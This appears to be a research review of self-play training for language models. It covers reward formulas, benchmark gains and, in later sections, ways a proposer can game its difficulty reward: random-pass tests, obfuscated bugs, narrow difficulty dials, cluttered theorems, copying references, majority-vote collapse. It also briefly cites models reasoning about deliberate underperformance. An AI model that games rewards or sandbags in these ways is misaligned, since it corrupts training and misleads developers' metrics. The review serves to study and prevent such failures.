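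Researchers have since extended the loop beyond code and mathematics. *LongZero* (2026) cites versions for games and for agents. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role that writes code to draw images, so the solver can practise on visual problems. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge for tasks whose answers a program can't check.

### Where the correct answers come from

In Absolute Zero, the proposer doesn't have to supply the answer to its own problem, because Python can compute it by running the program, even when the model can't reliably predict the output.

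*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real software. The proposer explores a code repository and breaks it, for example by deleting code or undoing an old change. It also works out how to run the tests, and removes or weakens some of them to hide the bug. The system accepts the bug only if enough tests passed beforehand, enough of them fail afterwards, and every file changed to create the bug contributes to a failure. The solver sees what the proposer removed from the tests, which shows what the repaired code must do. It succeeds if all the specified tests pass. Since the original code passes them, every accepted bug has at least one known fix.

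A proof checker needs no answer key because it can check each step of the solver's proof. Zhao and colleagues mention Minimo, a 2024 system that trains one agent to write conjectures and another to prove them. But the checker can confirm that a conjecture is true only once it has a proof, so if every attempt fails, the conjecture may be false or just too hard.

In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the proposer receives an answer from public training data, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it. To check the question, the solver must first answer it from the documents the proposer found, without searching. If it succeeds, it attempts the question several times with a search engine and without those documents. A language model decides whether the answers match, so the marking is less certain than marking by a program.

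R-Zero has no outside source of answers and relies on pseudo-labels, so its s measures agreement among the solver's attempts.

### Four reward formulas

The table shows each system's reward for a valid problem, as if all four used eight attempts.

| System | Reward | 0 correct | 1 correct | 2 correct | 4 correct | 6 correct | 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − s, but 0 if s = 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
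| Self-play SWE-RL | 1 − (1 + a)s, but −a if s is 0 or 1; a = 0.8 | −0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| R-Zero | 1 minus twice the distance between s and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Search Self-play | 1 − s | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

R-Zero also penalizes repetition. It groups questions with similar wording and reduces each question's reward by its group's share of the batch, but never below zero. If near-copies of one question make up a quarter of the batch, each loses 0.25.

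The Self-play SWE-RL reward looks different from Absolute Zero's, but for valid problems it is the same reward on another scale:

SWE-RL reward = (1 + a) × Absolute Zero reward − a.

The constant a therefore doesn't change which valid problems earn more than others, only how much more they earn than invalid ones, which get −1 in both systems. A valid problem that the solver always fails earns 1 more than an invalid one in Absolute Zero, but only 0.2 more in Self-play SWE-RL. Difficulty can change a valid problem's reward by up to 1.6 in Self-play SWE-RL, so it matters much more relative to validity than it does in Absolute Zero.

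### Which pass rate earns the most?

In the table, the Absolute Zero and SWE-RL rewards are highest for one success in eight. But the proposer can at best choose a problem's true pass rate p, and the measured rate then depends on chance. If p is 1/8, all eight attempts fail 34% of the time, in which case the proposer gets the lowest reward for a valid problem. It earns a higher reward on average with somewhat easier problems.

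Wei and colleagues analyse this by averaging the reward over the possible numbers of successes. For their formula, the average has a simple form. At s = 1, the expression 1 − (1 + a)s already equals −a, so the only exception is s = 0. There the expression would give 1, but the actual reward is −a, which is lower by 1 + a. All G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and the average of s is p, so

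expected reward = 1 − (1 + a)p − (1 + a)(1 − p)^G.

At the maximum, a small change in p leaves this unchanged, which requires G(1 − p)^(G − 1) = 1. The best pass rate for the proposer is therefore

p = 1 − G^(−1/(G − 1)).

For eight attempts this is 0.26, a little above the "around 0.2" that Wei and colleagues give. At that point, the benefit of making a problem slightly harder exactly offsets the added risk that all eight attempts will fail. The chance that they all fail is already about 9%.

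The constant a has dropped out. Absolute Zero's expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)^G, so it has the same maximum. In both systems, the number of attempts sets the target difficulty, even though neither reward formula mentions it:

| Attempts per problem | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the highest expected reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
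| Average size of GRPO's advantages, 2√(p(1 − p)) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A developer who raises the number of attempts from 8 to 16 to measure difficulty more accurately will also reward the proposer for harder problems, perhaps without noticing. The last row uses the large-group formula from earlier. With eight attempts, the target is still close enough to the middle for GRPO, but with 64 the solver's advantages are only half as large as they could be.

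Some rewards avoid this dependence. R-Zero's reward is symmetric around one half, so if s is an ordinary pass rate, its expected value peaks at p = 0.5 for any number of attempts. Wei and colleagues also consider rewards of the form s^m × (1 − s)^n, whose best pass rate is roughly m/(m + n) and approaches that value as the number of attempts grows. A developer who wanted a target near 0.25 could use s(1 − s)³.

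In Search Self-play, the expected reward for writing a question is 1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate, so it is highest for questions the solver can never answer. The document check is the only safeguard against impossible questions. If a question passes the check and the solver fails every attempt, it earns the full reward even though it provides no training signal for GRPO.

All these targets rely on the proposer being able to control difficulty precisely. The problems it writes may be far from those the reward favours.

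### Is one half the right target?

Huang and colleagues justify peaking R-Zero's reward at a pass rate of one half with a bound that Bae and colleagues derived for their difficulty filter. That bound holds only under a strong penalty for moving away from the initial policy, but R-Zero's training settings list a penalty of 0.01. If that is the β in the bound, the exact distance between the initial and ideal policies is greatest at a pass rate of about 0.01. The bound therefore gives little reason to aim for one half in R-Zero. The size of GRPO's advantages is a better argument, but it only weakly favours one half over, say, 0.3.

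Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this choice by retraining Absolute Zero with a reward that peaks at one half, as in R-Zero. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They suggest that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of the system. The drop is small, and they studied only Absolute Zero, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the result is better evidence that the exact target has little effect than that one half is a bad target.

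Absolute Zero compares each attempt with the average for the same role and type of task, whereas GRPO compares it with other attempts at the same problem. A problem that the solver always fails therefore still affects Absolute Zero's update, which weakens the usual argument for problems of medium difficulty.

### Reported gains

Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a 32-billion-parameter programming model from Meta for 150 steps. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. They also trained the same model on the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training.

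The gain of 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified is well beyond chance, since the standard error is about two points, though some of the benchmark's tests are faulty. The self-play model was trained without written issue descriptions, which both benchmarks use, so some of what it learned carried over to a different kind of prompt.

Zhao and colleagues used Absolute Zero to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's combined average on programming and mathematics from 40.2% to 50.4%. The model gained 5.0 points in programming and 15.2 in mathematics, although all its practice problems were about code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

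Absolute Zero's 50.4% was 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model trained on problems from people. But Absolute Zero started from the programming version of Qwen2.5-7B, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version. From the general version, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, below Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6%. With Llama3.1-8B, it gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for training on human data. These results show that training on a model's own problems can come close to training on human ones without anyone collecting a training set, but not that the model's problems are better.

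Chae and colleagues also gave Absolute Zero's models many attempts per problem. The trained models did better than the starting models with few attempts, but the starting models did as well or slightly better with many. Self-play may therefore have mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach.

R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%, and Qwen3-8B's from 48.6% to 53.7%. On three broader benchmarks, Qwen3-4B rose from 26.3% to 31.2%, although it trained only on math questions. The abstract reports gains of 6.5 and 7.5 points for Qwen3-4B, but the paper's detailed results show 7.4 and 4.8.

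Search Self-play has the largest gain, partly because its starting model was weak at the task. Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 22.3% to 48.7%. The instruction-tuned version rose from 41.5% to 49.5%, and three models already trained as search agents gained only about two points each. Much of the 26-point gain probably came from learning to use the search tool and give answers in the expected format.

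"Zero data" in some of these papers' titles refers only to the training problems. Search Self-play still takes its answers from existing datasets, and Self-play SWE-RL needs real code repositories. Wei and colleagues consider such outside material essential. They compare Absolute Zero to a person who can interact only with Python. That person could learn every detail of the language but not what real software contains.

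### Does rewarding difficulty help?

Three of the papers compare the full loop with a version in which the proposer writes problems but isn't trained. The figures are average scores on each paper's own benchmarks.

| System and model | Before training | Only the solver learns | Both learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6% | 45.0% | 49.9% |
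| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 52.1% | 53.7% |
| Search Self-play, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5% | 44.2% | 49.5% |

Training the proposer helped every time, by 1.4 to 5.3 points. It mattered most in Search Self-play, where the solver soon answered about 90% of an untrained proposer's questions correctly and then began to overfit. In Absolute Zero, training the proposer mattered less than showing it earlier problems. The average fell to 43.8% when the proposer didn't see them.

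These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the difficulty reward. A proposer that learns can also get better at writing valid problems, and when one model plays both roles, practice at writing problems may improve its solutions. Wei and colleagues tested the effect more specifically by replacing their reward with one that ignored the pass rate and gave 1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. The original reward had only a slight advantage, which they call largely negligible.

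They suspect that the pass rate is too noisy for the proposer to learn much from it. A calculation with Absolute Zero's formula supports this. With eight attempts per problem, the average reward is 0.65 at the ideal pass rate of 0.26 and 0.50 at a pass rate of 0.5. The reward for a single problem at the ideal pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is larger than the gap between those averages. The average reward is also nearly flat around its maximum, staying above 0.6 for pass rates from 0.17 to 0.37. The proposer would therefore need many rewards to distinguish a good difficulty from a slightly wrong one, and it can't tell from a single number what made a problem hard.

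Even without a difficulty reward, the problems can change as the solver improves, because the same model writes and solves them. Wei and colleagues trained a model only to repair valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, and it did worse than a model trained in the full self-play loop. They attribute the difference to the loop's continuing supply of new bugs, though the loop also trains the model to write bugs.

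Problems in Absolute Zero get harder as training proceeds. Chae and colleagues collected 800 of them from different stages of training and gave them all to the same two models, one trained with self-play and one not. Both models had lower pass rates on the later problems. Neither model changed during the test, so the problems must have become harder, at least for models of this kind.

Wei and colleagues advise against letting the proposer learn to maximise its reward perfectly, because it could reach the target pass rate with problems that teach the solver nothing.

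## How can the difficulty reward be gamed?

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, but not on why it fails. A problem can therefore reach the best-paid pass rate without teaching the solver anything useful. The result may depend partly on chance, the problem may be needlessly complicated, or it may be a slightly bigger version of one the solver has already practised. A proposer could do any of these with the digit-sum problem:

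| Source of difficulty | Version of the problem | What the solver can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Count the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to n, where the program picks n at random after the solver has answered | Nothing |
| Artificial complexity | The original question, buried among conditions that don't affect the answer | Mostly how to ignore such conditions |
| One narrow dimension | The original question for numbers with four digits, then five, then six | How to count digit sums in longer numbers |

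If the solver gets two of eight attempts right, each version earns the same reward as a problem that teaches a new method.

### A proposer that controls chance

Wei and colleagues describe the most extreme case in an appendix to their paper on Self-play SWE-RL. In chess or Go, they note, enough self-play can lead to superhuman skill. They argue that a good enough proposer would instead bring the solver's learning to a halt:

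1. For a valid problem, the proposer's reward depends only on the solver's measured pass rate.
2. With a fixed number of attempts, one true pass rate gives the highest expected reward. For eight attempts, it is 0.26.
3. The proposer can build a problem that the solver passes with exactly this probability.
4. Nothing the solver does can change that probability.
5. The proposer therefore earns its best expected reward whatever the solver does, and the solver has nothing to learn.

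Game theorists call such a strategy *dominant*, meaning that no other strategy does better, whatever the other player does.

The first two steps follow from the reward formula. The third and fourth depend on how much of the problem the proposer controls. In Self-play SWE-RL, the proposer controls a lot, since it writes both the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their results.

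The simplest trick would be a test that ignores the code and passes at random 26% of the time. If the system required repeatable results, the test could compute a number from the text of the submitted code and use it to decide whether to pass. The same code would always get the same result, but eight different repairs would get effectively random results. The original code also has to pass, so the test would make an exception for it. This exception slightly weakens the fourth step, because a solver that restored the original code exactly would always pass.

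Preventing the proposer from changing the tests doesn't fully solve the problem. The proposer could add a random failure to the code itself, then obfuscate the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy isn't strictly dominant, since the solver could still lower its pass rate by breaking something else. But the solver has no reason to do that.

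Such a training run would look healthy. At a pass rate of 0.26, about 91% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, so GRPO would compute an update for nearly every problem. But the successful attempts would differ from the failed ones only by luck, so the updates would average out to zero. The proposer would still earn about 0.37 per problem throughout training, the highest average its formula allows.

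### A proposer with one dial

A proposer that can't control chance may be able to control difficulty through a single setting. Wei and colleagues call such a proposer a "tunnel-vision challenger" and give long multiplication as an example. If the solver often fails on long numbers, the proposer can adjust the number of digits until the pass rate is right, then add more as the solver improves.

This argument rests on weaker assumptions. The setting must change the pass rate predictably, the solver must never master every value of the setting, and the reward must not depend on variety. Wei and colleagues think the second assumption is plausible for multiplication, because a model presumably can't learn to multiply numbers of unlimited length.

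Another such setting is the number of separate problems the solver must get right to pass. If it solves each one 80% of the time, it passes a chain of six problems 26% of the time. If its accuracy rises to 90%, a chain of 13 brings the pass rate back to about 25%, as does a chain of 26 at 95% accuracy. The proposer can keep lengthening the chain without introducing a new kind of problem. In software, it could hide one type of bug under more and more obfuscation.

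Unlike a random test, a dial does teach the solver something for a while. The experiments on implicit curricula showed that practising three-digit multiplication also helps with slightly shorter or longer numbers. The main drawback is that the solver doesn't practise anything else. Dials can still be useful when developers decide how many to use, as with the 400 problem generators in ZAYA1-8B's training. In self-play, however, the difficulty reward doesn't encourage the proposer to use more than one.

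### Could a proposer find these strategies?

Wei and colleagues add, however, that a proposer unaware of its own setting may be unable to design such strategies, even if it is superintelligent. To plan a random test with the ideal pass rate, for example, it would have to know that a solver will make eight attempts and how the results determine its reward.

Reinforcement learning can still push a proposer towards some of these strategies even if it does not plan them. Suppose the proposer writes two equally useful theorems, one of which happens to contain an extra clause. If the solver proves the plain theorem in six of eight attempts and the cluttered one in four, Absolute Zero's formula gives the plain theorem a reward of 0.25 and the cluttered one 0.50. Training then makes cluttered theorems slightly more likely. Over thousands of problems, the theorems can become very cluttered.

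Artificial complexity and narrow dials are probably the easiest strategies to find by trial and error, because each small step can earn a little more reward. Trial and error is less likely to find a disguised random test, which earns nothing until several parts work together.

A solver that deliberately held down its own pass rate would be a different problem. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this only in models they had trained to underperform, but unmodified frontier models sometimes reasoned about underperforming deliberately when they had enough information about their training.

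Wei and colleagues propose three precautions that limit how far a proposer can exploit its reward, though none removes the flaw in the reward. Developers should base the proposer's problems on large and varied real material, such as code repositories. They should keep the proposer close to its original, instruction-based behaviour and stop self-play before it settles on a narrow strategy. They also shouldn't use self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the training includes current human language, because two models can communicate well in ways people don't understand. With these precautions, Wei and colleagues think a proposer can still learn to write valid problems and to judge difficulty a little better.

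### Theorems full of "or"

The clearest example of artificial complexity comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* by Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026). They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for each one the solver hadn't yet proved. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer earned 1 − s, or nothing if the solver failed all eight attempts. It also earned nothing for the easiest 30% of its theorems in each batch. In the full system, a language model also scored the quality of each proposed theorem, and the proposer's reward was the product of the two scores.

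When Bailey and colleagues removed the judge, the proposer eventually began writing long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them had conclusions containing "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length of those in the target theorems.

The proposer can lower the pass rate without introducing new mathematics by adding alternatives to a theorem with "or". This makes the theorem weaker, because proving any one alternative is enough. But it can also make the theorem harder to prove, because the solver has to find an alternative it can prove among many that may be false or irrelevant.

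Without the judge, the proposer produced far more theorems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer of the targets throughout the run. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that the solver would eventually prove 65.5% of the targets without the judge and 67.1% with it. This gap of 1.6 points is not far above the 1.1 points below which they advise caution.

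The system without a judge also did clearly better on the target theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning, and better than a version whose proposer wrote theorems but wasn't trained. So gaming the reward didn't cancel the benefits of self-play, perhaps partly because the collapse became pronounced only after about four million rollouts, when the solver had already learned a good deal.

In another version, the proposer never saw the target theorems and earned its reward from pass rates alone. It wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved no more of the targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. The version without a judge, whose proposer saw the targets, did much better. Most of its advantage probably came from writing theorems related to them.

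Chen and Li (2026) report in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that earlier theorem provers had similar problems. The developers of STP, a self-play prover, had to filter out inelegant theorems, and Minimo's proposer wrote longer conjectures rather than deeper ones.

Chen and Li also show why counting proved theorems can hide the problem. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the count grows exponentially over rounds of self-play. But the theorems might all be closely related, such as increasingly complex arithmetic problems. They therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of those the model can already prove. A step links two theorems if any model of a given type would have nearly the same success rate on both. Two models that can each prove six theorems may score very differently on this measure if one model's six all belong to the same cluster.

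### One-line bugs

Proposed problems can also be too superficial. When Wei and colleagues told their model to introduce a bug without saying how, it tended to change a single line, for example from `var = 0` to `var = 1`. Self-play still improved the model, but less than when they told the proposer to remove large pieces of code. Mixing that instruction with one to undo selected changes from the project's history worked best.

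The superficial bugs probably aren't a case of reward gaming. The reward penalises a bug that the solver always fixes almost as heavily as an invalid one, so it discourages the easiest bugs. More likely, the model produces superficial bugs by default when it has little guidance. Changing the instructions corrected this, but the difficulty reward didn't. This fits Wei and colleagues' other finding that rewarding difficulty added almost nothing to a simple reward for valid bugs.

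### Loss of variety

A proposer that relies on one dial should produce less and less varied problems. Three papers measure variety in different ways.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) introduces a method called Prism and compares it with R-Zero. Mishra used a language model to turn each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Mishra grouped the embeddings of about 12,500 MATH problems into 128 fixed clusters, then assigned each question from R-Zero's proposer to the nearest cluster. One cluster received 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of them asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

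*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared questions by the methods needed to solve them instead of by their wording. A coding model translated each question into a short Python program that solves it, and the researchers compared embeddings of the programs. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels can produce almost the same program. As a second check, they asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar questions from earlier rounds.

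Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, measured the share of problems on the most common topic. They trained a proposer with a reward based on the predictions of a *probe*, a small classifier. The probe used the internal activations of a frozen language model to predict whether the solver would succeed in one to three of eight attempts. This avoided running the solver on each new problem, which can take tens of minutes in software engineering.

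| Study | Proposer | Measure of variety | Before or early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | R-Zero, mathematics | Clusters in use, out of 128 | 89 | 65 |
| Mishra | R-Zero, mathematics | Share of questions in the ten largest clusters | 61% | 80% |
| Li and colleagues | R-Zero, mathematics | Share of new questions equivalent to earlier ones | 71% | 84% |
| Wolf and colleagues | Python puzzles for a 3B solver | Share on the most common topic | 32% | 74% |
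| Wolf and colleagues | Python puzzles for a 7B solver | Share on the most common topic | 29% | 67% |
| Wolf and colleagues | Mathematics for a 3B solver | Share on the most common topic | 61% | 75% |
| Wolf and colleagues | Mathematics for a 7B solver | Share on the most common topic | 61% | 52% |

Variety fell in every case except the last, though each measure has weaknesses. Mishra's clusters can't represent kinds of problem that are missing from MATH, and the results might change with another embedding model. Li and colleagues compared each new question with a growing collection, so the chance of finding a match would rise even if the proposer stayed the same. But under their own method, R-Diverse, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53% despite the same growth. The loss of variety in R-Zero is also hard to dismiss because it appears under such different measures.

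R-Zero's repetition penalty doesn't prevent this, because it compares only the wording of questions in the same batch. A proposer can avoid the penalty by rewording a question or by returning to one from an earlier round. Li and colleagues found that the penalty fell during training even as repetition rose by their own measures.

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the most common topic among the Python puzzles for the 3B solver was sorting order. As the puzzles concentrated on this topic, their difficulty did improve. When the researchers ran the solver, the share of puzzles in the target range had risen from 10.1% to 20.0%. Some of the narrowing may come from quirks of the probe, since the reward was only the probe's prediction. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the largest topic's share from 74% to 69% for the 3B solver and from 67% to 54% for the 7B solver. But they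 didn't train a solver on the puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show how much the lost variety would harm training.

Wolf and colleagues' results also support Wei and colleagues' advice to keep the proposer close to its original behaviour. When Wolf's team weakened the penalty for moving away from the initial model, more problems reached the target difficulty, but the problems became less varied. With the weakest penalty they tried on mathematics, the run collapsed completely.

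Li and colleagues provide some evidence of harm in R-Zero. With Qwen3-4B, R-Zero's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 49.1% after three rounds but only 42.9% after five, almost back to the initial 42.6%. Lost variety may not be the only cause, because R-Zero also trains on pseudo-labels, which can be wrong. But R-Diverse uses pseudo-labels too, and its average rose to 52.6% over five rounds. R-Diverse makes two main changes, penalising similarity to earlier questions and comparing questions by their solution methods instead of their wording. Removing either change left the average at about 50%, so each seems to prevent much of the decline.

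### Copying the reference

A reward that replaces the difficulty reward can be gamed in new ways. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward based on how much a new problem is likely to help with problems the developer cares about. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradient from a correct solution to the new problem and the gradient from solutions to a set of reference problems. It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Only problems that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails are eligible.

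In self-play with Python problems, the references were 32 problems from MATH. Compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, this method raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 points on mathematics, over three runs each. The programming result is more reliable because the mathematics scores varied between runs by about as much as the gain. The programming result supports the view that a model can learn more from some problems than from others with the same pass rate.

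In Lean, however, the reference for each new theorem was the proof of a theorem in the proposer's prompt. A copy of that theorem has almost the same proof, and therefore almost the same gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many differing from the original only in their names. With a plain difficulty reward, near-copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

Reducing the reward for theorems that shared many tokens with the original kept copying below 0.5% for most of the run. But the version that copied freely proved, on average, about three more of the 3,323 target theorems than the version with a difficulty reward. Each version was run only once, so the difference means little, but it suggests that a developer who tracked only the number of proved theorems could have missed the copying. The Python experiments avoided this loophole by never showing the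 proposer the reference problems.

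## What happens when the model also decides which answers are right?

Most systems in which a proposer games its reward still use Python or Lean to check the solver's answers. R-Zero has no such check for its plain-language questions, so the solver supplies both the attempts and the pseudo-labels used to grade them.

As a result, a problem looks hard if the solver's answers vary widely and easy if they agree, whether or not any of them is right.

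### Five rollouts that agree on a wrong answer

In the earlier example of a pseudo-label, five of eight rollouts on the digit-sum problem gave the wrong answer 21, and only two gave the correct answer, 15. GRPO's advantages depend on who marks them:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 5 | −0.58 | 0.77 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 1.73 | −1.29 |
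| Another wrong answer | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The vote reverses the sign of the advantage for seven of the eight rollouts. The resulting update is no weaker than the one from the answer key, because the multiplier, σ, is 0.48 with the vote and 0.43 with the key.

The recorded pass rate is 5/8 instead of the true 2/8, so the problem looks moderately easy, and a filter that accepts pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 would keep it. As training makes 21 more common, the recorded pass rate rises towards 1 while the true one falls towards 0. On a chart of training rewards, the model appears to be mastering the problem. Once all eight rollouts answer 21, they receive the same reward and provide no training signal, so practice on the problem can no longer correct the mistake.

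The recorded pass rate can't be lower than the pass rate measured against the correct answer, because the correct answer can't be more common than the most common answer. Errors in the vote therefore always make problems look easier than they are.

Vague questions can also look hard. If the proposer leaves out the words "three-digit", some rollouts might count two-digit numbers and answer 5, while others count three-digit numbers and answer 15. The question then has no single right answer to learn, but the split makes it look like a question of intermediate difficulty.

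More rollouts make a majority vote more accurate only if the solver already gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the solver picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote among eight rollouts is right 71% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss, and a vote among 32 is right 87% of the time. If the solver picks the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 29% and 13%.

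### How often are the pseudo-labels wrong?

R-Zero's developers, Huang and colleagues, checked their pseudo-labels against answers from stronger models. In the first audit they took 200 questions from each of three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. A second audit used Gemini and also covered a version of R-Zero in which a single model wrote and solved the questions. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, along with its average score on the mathematics benchmarks, which was 42.6% before training:

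| Round | Correct labels, GPT-4o audit | Correct labels, second audit | Benchmark score | Correct labels, single model | Benchmark score, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1% | 63% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4% | 47% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1% | 33% | 45.6% |
| 4 | – | 42% | 46.5% | 34% | 43.9% |

The audits differ by 8 to 14 points, perhaps partly because GPT-4o and Gemini also make mistakes. The level is therefore uncertain, but both audits show the decline, which Huang and colleagues attribute to harder questions. The frozen first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

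R-Zero keeps only questions on which three to seven of ten attempts agree, and this filter probably adds to the errors. The lower limit removes the least reliable votes, but the upper limit removes questions that the solver nearly always answers the same way, where the vote is usually more trustworthy. Even so, removing the filter lowered average scores by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 points on broader benchmarks.

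The model could still improve by imitating the majority vote, because the vote was correct more often than its individual attempts. In the GPT-4o audit, 63% of the third round's majority-vote labels were correct, while none of the solvers tested answered more than 50.5% of the same questions correctly.

Training does not start to do harm at a fixed error rate. The 4B model was still improving in the round when 49% of its labels were correct, but a 0.6B model peaked in the first round, when 71% were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that lost variety and amplified biases contribute to the decline. Other researchers measured growing repetition in R-Zero's questions, which fits that explanation.

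*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall for VisPlay, a system that writes questions about images. Its estimated label accuracy dropped from 72% to 61% over three rounds. Pseudo-labels can also improve. The method in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from a small labelled set and then labels an existing pool of problems over three rounds, and its label accuracy rose steadily. That method had no proposer making the problems harder or looking for questions on which the solver's answers disagree.

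The highest error rate in a large sample comes from video. Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Tempo-Zero*, describe a system in which programs render short videos, such as a shell game, and also compute the answers to multiple-choice questions about them. The model trains on these computed answers, so the researchers could check what a majority vote would have done instead. Across 7,420 groups of eight rollouts, the vote would have chosen a wrong answer 52.5% of the time:

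| What happened in the group | Share of all groups |
|---|---|
| At least one rollout was right, but a wrong answer won | 26.3% |
| All eight rollouts agreed on the same wrong answer | 14.8% |
| No rollout was right, and the wrong answers differed | 11.4% |

The unanimous errors are the most troublesome, because filtering for strong agreement would not remove them. The vote was wrong in 56.8% of groups for the 4B model and 48.2% for the larger 8B model. These rates may be unusually high, since the curriculum targeted questions near the limit of the solver's ability and the model often misread the videos. Rollouts can also agree by chance more easily when a question has only a few options than when it is open-ended.

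A vote also can't fix a question that makes no sense. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, to write and answer questions about unlabelled pictures. Without a quality check, the share of questions that were both valid and correctly labelled eventually fell below 10%. The model's average benchmark score rose from 48.2% before training to 50.4% after 40 steps, then fell to 44.9% after 60. That run switched between training the proposer and the solver every five steps. With switches every 20 steps, the score after 60 steps was 50.0%, so faster feedback between the two roles may have sped up the decline.

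### From agreement to a single answer

Collapse can happen without a proposer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used existing mathematics problems but hid the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each problem 32 times, and every rollout that matched the majority answer earned a reward of 1. They compared this with training on the true answers, using problems from MATH, past AIME competitions and the harder DAPO collection.

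At first, training by majority vote and training with an answer key gave similar results. With MATH and AIME problems, both reached about the same peak accuracy on separate competition tests. With DAPO's problems, majority-vote training reached about 75% of the answer-key run's final performance. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three sets.

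On DAPO's problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving. The training reward jumped at about the same time. The researchers read the outputs and found strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on MATH also collapsed when they continued it for more than two passes through the data.

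That behaviour maximises the reward. If 20 of 32 rollouts agree on an answer, the average reward is 0.63, whereas a model that answers "1" to every question gets 1.0. All the rollouts in each group then receive the same reward, so the reward provides no signal to change the model. The measured pass rate would be 100% on every problem in the collection, so the model would appear to have mastered them all.

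One of the three remedies Shafayat and colleagues tried was to stop training at the peak, which they could find with a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO's problems. Another was to collect the votes once, from the starting model, and keep them fixed. This stabilised training and performed comparably to continually updating the votes. The labels still contained the starting model's mistakes, but the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels.

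The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO's problems, chosen either by true pass rate or by how strongly the starting model's answers agreed. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through these problems and became comparable to that from training on the whole collection with true answers. Problems of medium difficulty are usually recommended when true answers are available, but easier ones may be a better choice when the model supplies its own labels, because more of those labels are right.

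### When does agreement help?

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and the collapse. They argue that rewards that come entirely from the model, including majority votes and measures of its confidence, all sharpen preferences the model already has.

For a majority vote, the argument uses the same ideal policy as Bae and colleagues' bound, which multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by exp(1/β). If the majority answer has probability m, its new probability is

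m × exp(1/β) / (m × exp(1/β) + 1 − m).

Take the digit-sum problem with β = 1, and suppose the solver's true probabilities match the eight rollouts. Moving to the ideal policy three times gives:

| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 21 | 63% | 82% | 92% | 97% |
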